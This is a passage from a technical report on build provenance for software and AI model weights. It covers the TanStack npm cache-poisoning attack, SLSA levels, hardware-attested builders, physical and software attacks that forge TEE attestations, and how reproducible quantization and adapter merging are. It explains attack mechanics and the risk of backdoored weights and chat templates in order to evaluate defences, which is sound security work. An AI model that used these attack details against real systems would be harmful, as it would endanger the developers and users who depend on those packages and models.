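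With an attestable build, the hardware would have tied the archive to a particular version of the repository. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that the attacker would then have had to put the malicious file in a repository, where other people could see it. This is better support for their weaker claim, that the method would have hindered the attack, than for the claim that it would have prevented it. They also list XZ Utils as an example of an insider planting a backdoor in a project's code or files, which they distinguish from compromising a build. Someone who can publish a project's releases can probably also commit a file to its repository. The attestation would have helped only if packagers had refused archives without one and somebody had examined the new file.

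Ordinary provenance from a hosted builder would also have tied the archive to the repository, even without a trusted execution environment (TEE), because the attacker worked through the project, not through a build service. A TEE would have added protection against the builder's operator, who had no part in the attack.

### TanStack: malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of them, react-router, has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to figures from the security company Socket cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. All 84 versions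 carried validly signed provenance that named TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch.

The attack began with a code change proposed by a stranger. One TanStack workflow automatically built such proposals, without a maintainer's approval, to measure their effect on package size. According to Tanner Linsley's account for the project, republished as traeai's *Postmortem*, the workflow's author had meant to give this job read-only access. The restriction did not cover GitHub's build cache, which the job shared with the workflow that publishes releases. The attacker's code left malicious files in the cache. Two minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

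Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache. Malicious code from the cache then took the job's short-lived identity token and used it to publish packages directly. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed. A second accepted fix started another run, which published a second malicious version of each package.

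The attacker didn't need permission to change TanStack's repository and didn't steal an npm password or a permanent key. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a GitHub-reviewed security advisory, the publishing workflow was unmodified. TanStack had assumed that a shared cache held only files from trusted jobs, and npm trusted any code that held the release job's token.

An outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alert for its own releases. Linsley considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages was slow because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to mark the versions as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove the files.

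The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm, then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. Infosecurity Magazine also lists a Guardrails AI package and a version of Mistral's Python package, which Dr. Web's *42 TanStack-Pakete vergiftet* describes as the company's official software kit. The attack also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

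These packages contain code, and none of the accounts reports a change to model weights. But AI teams install such libraries on the machines where they train, convert and serve models. OSV advises treating any machine that installed an affected TanStack version that day as compromised. For an AI team, that could include the machine that signs its models.

### The dispute over Level 3

The security companies StepSecurity and Dr. Web both reported that the TanStack packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. If they were right, the highest current build level did not stop a known kind of attack. StepSecurity added that provenance shows which pipeline produced a file, but not whether that pipeline behaved as intended.

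SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the attack broke Level 3's rules on caches and signing secrets. It concluded that a builder that met Level 3 would have prevented the attack.

The SLSA project wrote the levels and promotes their use, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its main point is correct. Linsley's account describes both the shared cache and the theft of the token, and the specification forbids both at Level 3. The reports that mentioned Level 3 were therefore wrong about the level, though StepSecurity's warning about what provenance can establish was right.

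A builder that allows cache poisoning doesn't meet Level 3 by definition, so the claim that Level 3 would have prevented the attack helps consumers only if they can tell beforehand which builders meet Level 3. They can't tell from the provenance, because it names only the builder. Security companies misjudged whether one of the most widely used builders met Level 3. SLSA's reply also doesn't show that any particular shared workflow on GitHub would have rejected the poisoned cache, so a team that wants this protection should check how its own workflow uses caches.

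A consumer who required Level 3 and had classified npm's builder correctly would have rejected the malicious packages, along with every legitimate TanStack release that used npm's built-in provenance. This rule would have pushed TanStack towards a safer builder, but it could not have distinguished the 84 malicious versions from the legitimate ones.

Checking for the expected builder, repository and workflow would not have helped, because all three were correct. The monitoring that SLSA recommends would have flagged both sets of TanStack packages because they appeared during failed runs, but those runs failed only because the attacker's code broke the tests.

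### Other methods against the same attack

An independent rebuild would have exposed the malicious TanStack packages. A rebuilder builds from the source code on its own machines, so it would not have loaded the poisoned cache. The attacker had added a file of about 2.3 megabytes to each package, and a clean rebuild would not have contained that file.

The rebuild would also have had to finish before users installed the software, because the malware ran during installation. If a mismatch had been reported the next day, victims would have learned only that they needed to change their passwords. Users who installed only versions that a rebuilder had already matched would have been safe, but they would have had to wait for every update, including urgent security fixes.

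A hardware-attested builder might well have missed the attack. Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype lets builds use the internet, so TanStack's workflow could have loaded the same cache there. By then, the observer would already have recorded the correct version of the source, and the malicious code could have reported the digest of a malicious package as the build's output. The hardware would then have signed an attestation with the correct measurement and source but the malicious package's digest.

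The enclave keeps out the machine's operator, but in this attack the malware entered through an input that the project's own workflow requested. Digest checks on the cached files would have blocked it, as would a builder such as Kettle that accepts only listed inputs.

TanStack switched off its build caches and stopped using the type of trigger that had run strangers' code with access to them, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five earlier cases to that trigger or a similar one, which ties the pair for the most common root cause. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* warns that when a release workflow is insecure, an attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build".

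Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that ten malicious versions of another npm package appeared in August, all with valid provenance. Users who checked only for a valid signature and a real repository were no better protected than in May.

### Hijacked accounts and altered source

Rebuilding works against SolarWinds and TanStack because the malware was not in the repository. An attacker who takes over a developer's account may be able to add malware to the repository itself. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that attackers had used one compromised GitHub account to spread password-stealing malware across hundreds of packages.

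Which checks work depends on what an intruder does with such an account. If they upload a malicious package directly to npm without changing the repository, a rebuild will differ from the package, and the package will lack provenance from the project's usual workflow. If they commit the malware to the repository and let the normal release process run, the package will pass every check discussed so far, because it matches the source it was built from.

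The defence has to come before the build. SLSA's reply recommends that consumers require source provenance as well as build provenance, so that a stolen account is not enough if a second person has to review each change. Hugenroth and colleagues describe a build that checks developers' signatures on the source code. This would stop an intruder who has only a developer's GitHub password, provided the signing key is kept on a separate device. Neither measure reliably stops a trusted insider who signs their own changes and can persuade a colleague to approve them.

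### A repository name that changes hands

Accurate provenance can also mislead if the name in it no longer belongs to the person the consumer has in mind. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* describes such a flaw, for which GitHub announced a fix in October 2026. A maintainer who uses npm's Trusted Publishing tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. GitHub issues the workflow a short-lived identity token each time it runs.

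GitHub gives every repository a permanent number as well as a name, and the token contains both, but npm checked only the name. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, its old name could become available. A stranger could then register that name, add a workflow with the expected filename and publish new versions of the package. Researchers at Bloom Security carried out the full attack on packages they controlled. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. They don't know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

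A package published this way has valid provenance that names the attacker's repository. Help Net Security suggests that users check whether the provenance names the repository the project is supposed to come from. This works if the project has moved and the user expects its new address. If the user still expects the old address, this check has the same flaw as npm's, because the attacker has taken over that exact name and the provenance will match it.

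Rebuilding avoids the problem only if the rebuilder identifies the real repository independently of the package's provenance. A rebuilder that takes the source address from the provenance will download the attacker's code and reproduce the attacker's package. An enclave can't identify the real repository either, but a consumer who expects source code with a specific digest would notice the substitution.

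GitHub's fix ties a publishing arrangement to the repository's permanent identity after its first successful use, and unused arrangements expire after 48 hours. In its statement, GitHub did not say whether the change also covers arrangements that had already published packages. Bloom says the equivalent feature for GitLab has the same weakness.

### Attacks and defences compared

The table assumes that rebuilders work independently and start from the repository, that consumers perform all the provenance checks, and that the TEE and the software inside it are sound. Level 2 and Level 3 refer to SLSA's build levels, without source provenance.

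| Attack | Reproduction | SLSA Level 2 | SLSA Level 3 | Hardware-attested builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source altered**, as with a hijacked account | Misses it. Every rebuilder compiles the same malicious source and gets the same file. | Misses it. The provenance correctly names the official repository. | Misses it. Isolation protects the build, not the source code. | Misses it. The hardware signs the digest of the malicious source. |
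| **Dependency or cache poisoned**, as at TanStack | Catches a poisoned cache, which rebuilders don't share. Misses a malicious dependency that they all download. | Misses both. Builds may be able to influence each other, and the list of dependencies may be incomplete. | Stops a poisoned cache by isolating builds. Misses a malicious dependency, because the level doesn't cover dependencies. | Catches a substituted file only if the build checks its digest. Misses a dependency that was malicious when the developer chose it. |
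| **Builder compromised**, as at SolarWinds | Catches it if the build is deterministic and a rebuilder has the source. | Misses it. The compromised builder can sign a false record. | Stops an attacker who comes in through another customer's build. Misses one who controls the whole service. | Stops an attacker outside the enclave, who can't alter the build without changing the measurement. |
| **Artifact swapped later**, as on a hacked download server | Catches it if someone has rebuilt the original. The swapped file has a different digest. | Catches it. The file's digest doesn't match the signed provenance. | Catches it by the same comparison as Level 2. | Catches it. The digest doesn't match the one the hardware signed. |
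| **Identity confused**, as with the npm flaw | Catches it only if the rebuilder already knows the real repository. | Catches it only if the consumer expects a different name from the one the attacker took. | No better than Level 2, since isolating builds doesn't show who owns a name. | Catches it if the consumer expects a particular source digest. A name alone is not enough. |

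## What a hardware-attested builder still asks you to trust

A builder inside a TEE could have kept the SolarWinds intruders out of the build if the TEE and the software inside it were sound. Arko and Asad write that Kettle's users no longer have to trust the host's operating system, the cloud provider's administrators, other customers on the same machine, or the servers that distribute the result. Users must still trust the hardware maker and its signing keys, the firmware and the cryptography. They also depend on the source repository and package registries to supply the files they name. Arko and Asad leave physical attacks by the machine's operator out of their threat model.

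A TEE removes the need to trust many people, but it concentrates the remaining trust in a few companies, and a failure at one of them affects every builder that uses its hardware.

| What the consumer relies on | What a failure could allow | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware maker's keys | Anyone with a copy can sign a false record of any build | Requiring the same result from other makers' hardware |
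| Firmware | The host can alter a build or forge a report | Updates, and a minimum version in the consumer's policy |
| The builder image | The builder signs false records under a measurement the consumer accepts | A reproducible image that other people rebuild |
| The transparency log | Users miss a revocation notice, or see different entries from the publisher | Independent witnesses who compare copies of the log |
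| Whoever holds the machine | They extract its keys with added hardware | Accepting only machines in known data centres |

A consumer can verify the hardware's signature without the log, so the log matters least for a single check. Hugenroth and colleagues use it mainly to spread revocation notices and let publishers watch for misuse.

### The builder's own image

The consumer needs a source for the measurement an honest builder should have. If that source is the company that runs the builder, the consumer is trusting that company again. A dishonest company could publish the measurement of an image that secretly swaps in backdoored weights, and the hardware would still sign every build correctly.

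The consumer could instead ask for proof that another hardware-attested builder produced the image. But that builder has an image too, which raises the same question, so the chain has to end in something other than an attestation. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that attestable builders could produce later images, but that the first should come from a reproducible build that starts from as little existing code as possible. They leave that step to future work. Arko and Asad point out that TEE Compile doesn't specify how a consumer would get a trustworthy measurement either.

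Kettle's developers address the problem by making each release reproducible:

1. They compile Kettle with StageX, a set of build tools that is itself reproducible.
2. They assemble the virtual machine's image from that program and a public recipe, then publish the image's measurement.
3. A verifier rebuilds the image from the public source and computes the measurement independently.
4. If the two values match, the verifier adds the measurement to a list of accepted ones, along with the type of processor and the oldest firmware they will accept.

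The image doesn't depend on what customers build with it, so one reproducible build can support any number of builds that nobody could repeat. That is a good bargain, since the Kettle team has to make only its own software deterministic. (In Kettle's stricter mode, which puts the inputs into the image, each set of inputs would have its own measurement, and the consumer would have to recompute it.)

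The verifier still has to read the source code for backdoors and trust their own build tools. Most consumers will do neither. Arko and Asad let them use a list that someone else has checked and signed, but consumers then have to trust that person or company.

### How often anyone can check a measurement

Few TEE developers do as much as Kettle's to let outsiders verify their software. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 deployments of TEE software, drawn from a GitHub list of projects for Intel's SGX and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, outsiders could not rebuild the software and check the result, because the developers had not published the source code, or had published neither a reference measurement nor a release file from which to compute one.

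The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27. Using only public documentation, they compiled 25 and reproduced the published measurement for seven. Another three matched after the developers supplied missing details, for a total of ten. Ten in 115 mostly reflects how little developers publish, so ten in 27 is a better guide to how often a published measurement can be reproduced.

Many of the causes were mundane. A rebuild of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework matched once its developers revealed the name of their build folder. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04 as the build platform, but the official release was built on Debian 11. Two other projects generated a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured files, so no two builds could match. Tools that pin a build's inputs seemed to help. Among the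 84 non-academic projects, the researchers reproduced three of the seven that mainly used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, but only three of the 57 with no identifiable build system.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, only one of whom called reproducibility a priority. Seven understood "reproducible" to mean that other people could get the same results from a program or an experiment, and three understood it to mean that others could build the same file. At one organisation, a single employee spent only five or six weeks on reproducibility and produced a script that lets users repeat the build. But the developer who called it a priority said that customers lose interest when they learn what verification involves, and settle for a checkbox. Another developer pointed out that letting outsiders verify an urgent security fix means publishing its source code at once, which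 shows attackers the flaw before users have updated.

None of the 27 tested projects appears to be a build service, so the study doesn't show how hardware-attested builders perform. Of its 115 deployments, 95 use SGX, which protects a single program, whereas Kettle runs in a whole virtual machine. The few results available suggest that virtual machines can be reproduced, though one interviewee thought they were too large. All four AMD projects with source code and a reference measurement reproduced without help, compared with three of 22 for SGX. The only such project for TDX, Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines, matched on two of its five measured values.

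The study does show that consumers can't assume a TEE product comes with a measurement they can check. Before relying on an attested builder, they should ask for its source code, its reference measurement and evidence that someone outside the company has matched the two.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its slot. The attacks exploit the way server TEEs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, and the processor can't tell old data from new.

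Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on servers with DDR4 memory. According to Intel, the WireTap device passively reads encrypted memory, and the attacker works out which ciphertext stands for which value. The Battering RAM device redirects memory addresses, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. Intel says either attack can reach the keys that sign SGX attestations. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

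TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended WireTap's approach to DDR5 memory and so to the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. According to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the same confidential virtual machines. An AI company that fine-tunes or tests a model on a GPU inside a TEE is therefore exposed as well. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device that drops some writes to memory, so that the processor reads old data as if it were current. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

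These attacks require someone to open the server and install the device. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), and DDRop requires control of the server's software. The owner of a machine has both physical and software access, and a technician at a cloud company might be able to get both.

According to *TEE Anchor*, a builder in a guarded data centre is harder to attack physically, but the usual check of the signature and the measurement doesn't establish where the machine is. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and sign a report with Kettle's measurement and the digest of a false provenance document. That document could name the volunteer's repository, the official Qwen weights and a backdoored GGUF file. The attacker wouldn't need to run a build. *Physical integrity, attestation,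 and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A consumer who accepts reports from any genuine machine therefore depends on the physical security of all of them.

Intel and AMD do not regard this as a defect. Intel says its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD plans no mitigations because it considers physical attacks out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments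 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

*TEE Anchor* argues that a fix requires new memory-encryption hardware and that waiting for one isn't realistic as of 2026. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it slowed performance.

Before TEE.fail, Hugenroth and colleagues included attackers with physical access in their threat model and expected memory encryption to stop them, though they acknowledged that TEEs had known vulnerabilities. Arko and Asad's narrower claim is easier to defend after TEE.fail.

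Consumers can reduce the danger by accepting reports only from machines they can identify. Intel says that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines hold. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations formally endorse their own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also seeks assurance that a confidential virtual machine runs in a data centre. Under these proposals, the consumer must again trust the operator, this time to guard its servers and list them honestly. Even so, the consumer is better off worrying only about people who can open a server than having to trust every administrator with a password.

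### Attacks by software alone

Some flaws let a malicious host defeat a TEE without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, which let the host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. In January, The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reported a flaw that let a host run its own code inside such a machine. If that machine were a builder, the host could use that access to rewrite the provenance, and genuine hardware would then sign it. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack that forges AMD reports.

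AMD treats these flaws differently from physical attacks and has released updates for Fabricked and StackWarp. But the decision to install them belongs to the host's operator, the party the consumer is trying not to trust. A list of accepted measurements therefore also needs a minimum firmware version.

Even this check depends on the attestation keys staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive those keys. Someone with that seed could sign a report listing the latest firmware, whatever the machine is running.

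### Revocation and artifacts already signed

When a flaw becomes known, consumers can stop accepting the old firmware, and a hardware maker can withdraw its approval of a machine whose key has leaked. These steps protect future builds. But the signatures on existing artifacts' attestations still verify, so a tool that checks only the signature will still accept them.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose publishing revocation notices in the transparency log. A consumer's software would then require an up-to-date proof from the log before accepting an artifact, and so would detect any notice that applied.

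The log also helps date a record. Suppose the volunteer's conversion entered the log in March and researchers published a flaw in June. The entry proves that nobody forged the record after reading about the flaw, but someone may have known about the flaw before it was published. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, about eight months before the public disclosure. If a record was never in the log, its date can't be trusted, because an attacker with a stolen key can write any date into the provenance.

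Revocation therefore identifies artifacts whose evidence has become unreliable, without showing which of them are malicious. If the build is reproducible, anyone can repeat it and restore confidence in the same file. Otherwise the publisher has to rebuild on patched hardware and release a file with a new digest, which doesn't reveal whether the old file contained a backdoor. Anything that refers to the old digest, such as an audit certificate or the record of a later conversion, then needs replacing too.

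Physical attacks are harder to handle because there is no repaired firmware version to require. The maker can only block individual machines, once someone discovers which machine's key has leaked. A publisher who watches the log might discover this, since a forged record may appear there as a build the publisher never ran. That works only if consumers refuse artifacts missing from the log.

### The same build on several makers' hardware

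Consumers can avoid depending on one hardware maker by combining the two methods. In the arrangement that Hugenroth and colleagues propose, three attested builders run the same reproducible build on hardware from different makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the digests that the builders report, and D the digest of the file the consumer has. The consumer accepts the file only if

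D₁ = D₂ = D₃ = D

An honest builder reports the digest of a faithful build, so a tampered file passes only if all three builders report false digests. The consumer is safe if at least one maker's TEE is sound, and doesn't need to know which one.

The arrangement also makes it easier to find rebuilders. A consumer normally has to judge whether a rebuilder's staff are honest, but with a TEE, a build from a stranger's machine can count as independent evidence. Hugenroth and colleagues think that existing reproducible projects might therefore need fewer rebuilders. They have not tested the arrangement, because their prototype runs only on Amazon's hardware.

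Hardware from different makers can share a weakness, however. TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD, so an attacker with one server of each kind could forge two of the three reports. Using different makers protects better against a dishonest maker or a flaw in one product than against an attack on a design they share. If the builders run the same observer and sandbox software, a bug in it could affect all three.

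The comparison works only if honest builders produce identical files. Suppose three of them fine-tune Qwen on the same data, and small differences in the arithmetic give each a different adapter. All three attestations are valid, but D₁, D₂ and D₃ differ. The consumer has to choose one adapter, and the only evidence for it comes from one maker's hardware. If that hardware has a backdoor, the other two attestations can't reveal it, because they describe different files. Accepting similar weights instead would have the same weakness as OSS Rebuild's looser comparison.

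A deterministic step can also fail if its output depends on the type of processor. The consumer therefore depends on a single hardware maker for builds that nobody can repeat, which are the builds where a TEE helps most.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) replaces the hardware's signature with a proof of compilation. The builder and the user first agree on a compiler and its digest. The builder then runs the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records every instruction, turns the run into a set of equations and derives the proof from them.

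The prototype produced a valid proof for each of the 252 C programs tested. Of these, 200 were randomly generated and 52 were single files from OpenSSL and libsodium, two widely used cryptography libraries. In tests, the checks also caught each attempt to swap the compiler, change the source or the output, or reuse an old proof with different source code. The table gives the overhead for the random programs.

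| | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.07 s |
| Compilation with a proof | 79 s | 979 s |
| Checking the proof | 50 s | 69 s |
| Size of the proof file | 2.8 MB | 114 MB |

Making the proof took roughly 8,600 times as long as ordinary compilation, and checking it took more than 5,000 times as long as compiling the program again. Ron and Monperrus stress that the builder makes the proof only once and that checking is quicker than proving. For programs this small, though, anyone who has the source code and the compiler would do better to repeat the build.

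The method could become worthwhile for long builds, because the time needed to check a proof grew very little with the size of the program. The obstacle is the time needed to make the proof. Hugenroth and colleagues compiled Clang in 54 minutes on an ordinary server. If making a proof took 10,000 times as long as the build, a proof for Clang would take about a year. Ron and Monperrus expect proof generation to keep getting faster.

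The prototype is also far from a real build system. It uses ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines, and the researchers chose library files that ChibiCC could handle. The compiler outputs assembly code, so the proof doesn't cover the later steps that turn that code into a working program.

The user still has to know that the agreed compiler hasn't been tampered with, which is a smaller version of the builder-image problem. Either both sides build the compiler from source and get identical files, which is a reproducible build, or the user accepts the builder's copy. A compiler with Thompson's hidden modification would still yield a valid proof. The user must also trust the mathematics and the software that implements it. A bug in that software could let someone prove a compilation that never happened, but the code is open source, so outsiders can look for such bugs without a chip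 maker's cooperation.

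## Converting and quantizing weights

Weight conversion looks like the most practical step of an AI pipeline to repeat. It is rarely too expensive to run again, and if the second run produces exactly the same file, a consumer hardly needs a signed record from whoever did the first. Whether the files match exactly depends on how much arithmetic the conversion does, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

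### Why the order of additions matters

Models store their weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

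A program that splits a long sum across many GPU threads adds the numbers in a different order than one that adds them in sequence, so the two totals may differ slightly.

Compilers can also change a result without reordering anything. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one fused operation, which rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 = 1.2321 rounds to 1.23, and subtracting 1.23 leaves 0. The fused operation subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0021. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* describes how this broke a project that needed bit-exact output, after Apple's clang began fusing operations by default in version 14.

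The four common kinds of conversion differ in how far they depend on such sums. (A tensor is an array of numbers; a model's weights consist of hundreds of them.)

| Conversion | What fixes the output bytes | Can the arithmetic vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaging tensors in another format | Converter version, tensor names and order, metadata | No, because it only copies numbers |
| Rounding to lower precision | Rounding rule, number format for each tensor, tool version, compiler settings | Only if the tool searches for the best scale |
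| Quantizing with calibration data | The same things, plus the exact calibration file | Yes |
| Merging a low-rank adapter | Working precision, order of the sums, software library, processor, final rounding | Yes |

### Repackaging tensors

PyTorch, a framework for training models, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone loads the file. Hugging Face's safer format, Safetensors, contains only a text header and the raw numbers, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. Converting pickle to Safetensors copies the numbers unchanged, so untampered conversions of the same file always contain the same weights.

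The converted files can still differ if a model uses one tensor under two names, for example for both input and output. Hugging Face's conversion script keeps one name and lists the other in the metadata. Which name it keeps can depend on the installed version of the company's transformers library, so a rebuilder needs that version to get the same digest.

A rebuilder who can't match the whole file can compare the tensors one by one, but must then check the rest of the file separately. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that leave the weights unchanged and hide a backdoor in the chat template, the text pattern that formats a conversation as input for the model.

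### Rounding, with one block worked by hand

Reducing a weight from 32 bits to 16 means rounding it to the nearest 16-bit value. The usual rule breaks ties by choosing the value whose last binary digit is zero. The tool rounds the weights separately, without summing them, so any processor that follows the standard gives the same result.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few for a whole tensor. A quantizer therefore divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a 4-bit whole number, or code, for each weight. In a simple version, the scale is the largest absolute value in the block divided by 7. For the eight weights below, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

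| Step | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.46 |
| Divided by the scale | 7.0 | −3.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −5.8 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| Stored code | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Code times scale | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

The sixth weight falls exactly halfway between codes 2 and 3. Rounding ties to the even number gives 2, but a tool that rounds ties away from zero would store 3. Reducing the scale slightly to 0.0999999 also changes the code to 3, because the weight divided by the scale is then just over 2.5. The model then uses about 0.30 instead of 0.20.

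The simple method finds the scale without adding anything up. Quantizers for most popular GGUF formats instead try several scales for each block and keep the one with the smallest total error. That total is a sum of products, so fused multiply-add can change which scale is chosen.

Liu and Tsai tested this by quantizing the 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct file on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux PC. Repeating a conversion on the same machine always gave identical output. The three formats that search for a scale gave different files on the two machines, while the 8-bit format, which doesn't search, gave the same file on both. When they compiled the quantizer with fused arithmetic turned off, all four formats matched across the machines. The change had no measurable effect on how well the 4-bit model predicted text, but as of September 2026 llama.cpp's developers had not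 made this setting the default.

The name of a quantization format also doesn't fully specify how each tensor is stored. According to the *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Chinese counselling model, Q4_K_M stores most tensors at 4 bits and some important ones at 6. Publishers often adjust this mix. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantized versions of a small Qwen model from the format names alone, and none matched. When they instead read each tensor's format from the headers of the published files, all 23 matched on the PC.

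The quantizer is itself a program that has to be built. In *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, a change that llama.cpp accepted in January 2025, the developer bmwiedemann explains that different machines compiled different binaries from the same source because the build used instructions specific to the processor it ran on. The change turns this off for people who want a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce either of the two 4-bit files they tried from an older release that tailored its quantization code to the processor in this way. One was a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model whose 16-bit conversion had matched exactly. Their four attempts gave three different results.

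### Quantizing with calibration data

Some weights affect a model's answers more than others. To find the most influential ones, a publisher runs the model on sample text and records how strongly each part responds. llama.cpp saves these records in a file called an importance matrix, which the quantizer uses to store the more influential weights more accurately. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a collection of Polish and English text that the developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, built for this purpose.

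A rebuilder can repeat the quantization if the publisher releases the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories that had released theirs. After they also supplied the right format for each tensor and the right compiler setting, seven of the eight matched on the PC and five on the Arm machine. Two of the Arm failures were harmless because the machines had stored blocks of zeros with different but equivalent codes.

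Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix with the publisher's text, model and release of llama.cpp, but none of the 186 sets of values matched the publisher's. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to release the matrix and sign its digest, as Liu and Tsai recommend. A rebuilder can then confirm that the quantizer used that matrix, but not that the matrix is harmless.

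Other popular methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, usually run on GPUs. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the rounding errors, so a small early difference can spread through the rest of a tensor. Liu and Tsai did not test either method, and there appear to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often either one reproduces its output exactly.

### Merging a low-rank adapter

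A low-rank adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B. Merging adds their product to the base weights W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Each merged weight is

W′ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ + (α/r)(Bᵢ₁A₁ⱼ + Bᵢ₂A₂ⱼ + … + BᵢᵣAᵣⱼ)

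For example, let r = 2, α = 4 and the base weight be 0.50. With a row (0.1, −0.2) from B and a column (0.3, 0.05) from A, the sum in brackets is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, so the merged weight is 0.50 + (4/2) × 0.02 = 0.54.

The calculation takes little compute, but software libraries and processors add the r products in different orders, which can change the result slightly. Rounding to 16 bits removes most of these differences. If two orders typically give results that differ by one ten-thousandth of the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values, about one weight in 10,000 will round differently. In a model with 7 billion merged weights, that is about 700,000 mismatches, and a single mismatch is enough to change the digest.

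No one appears to have published measurements of how often merges reproduce exactly. In principle, a publisher could make merges reproducible by running them on a CPU with a fixed order of addition, a stated working precision and fused arithmetic turned off. A simpler solution is to release the adapter separately and have the user's software apply it when the model runs, instead of merging it. The user can then check the digests of the base and the adapter without trusting anyone to combine them.

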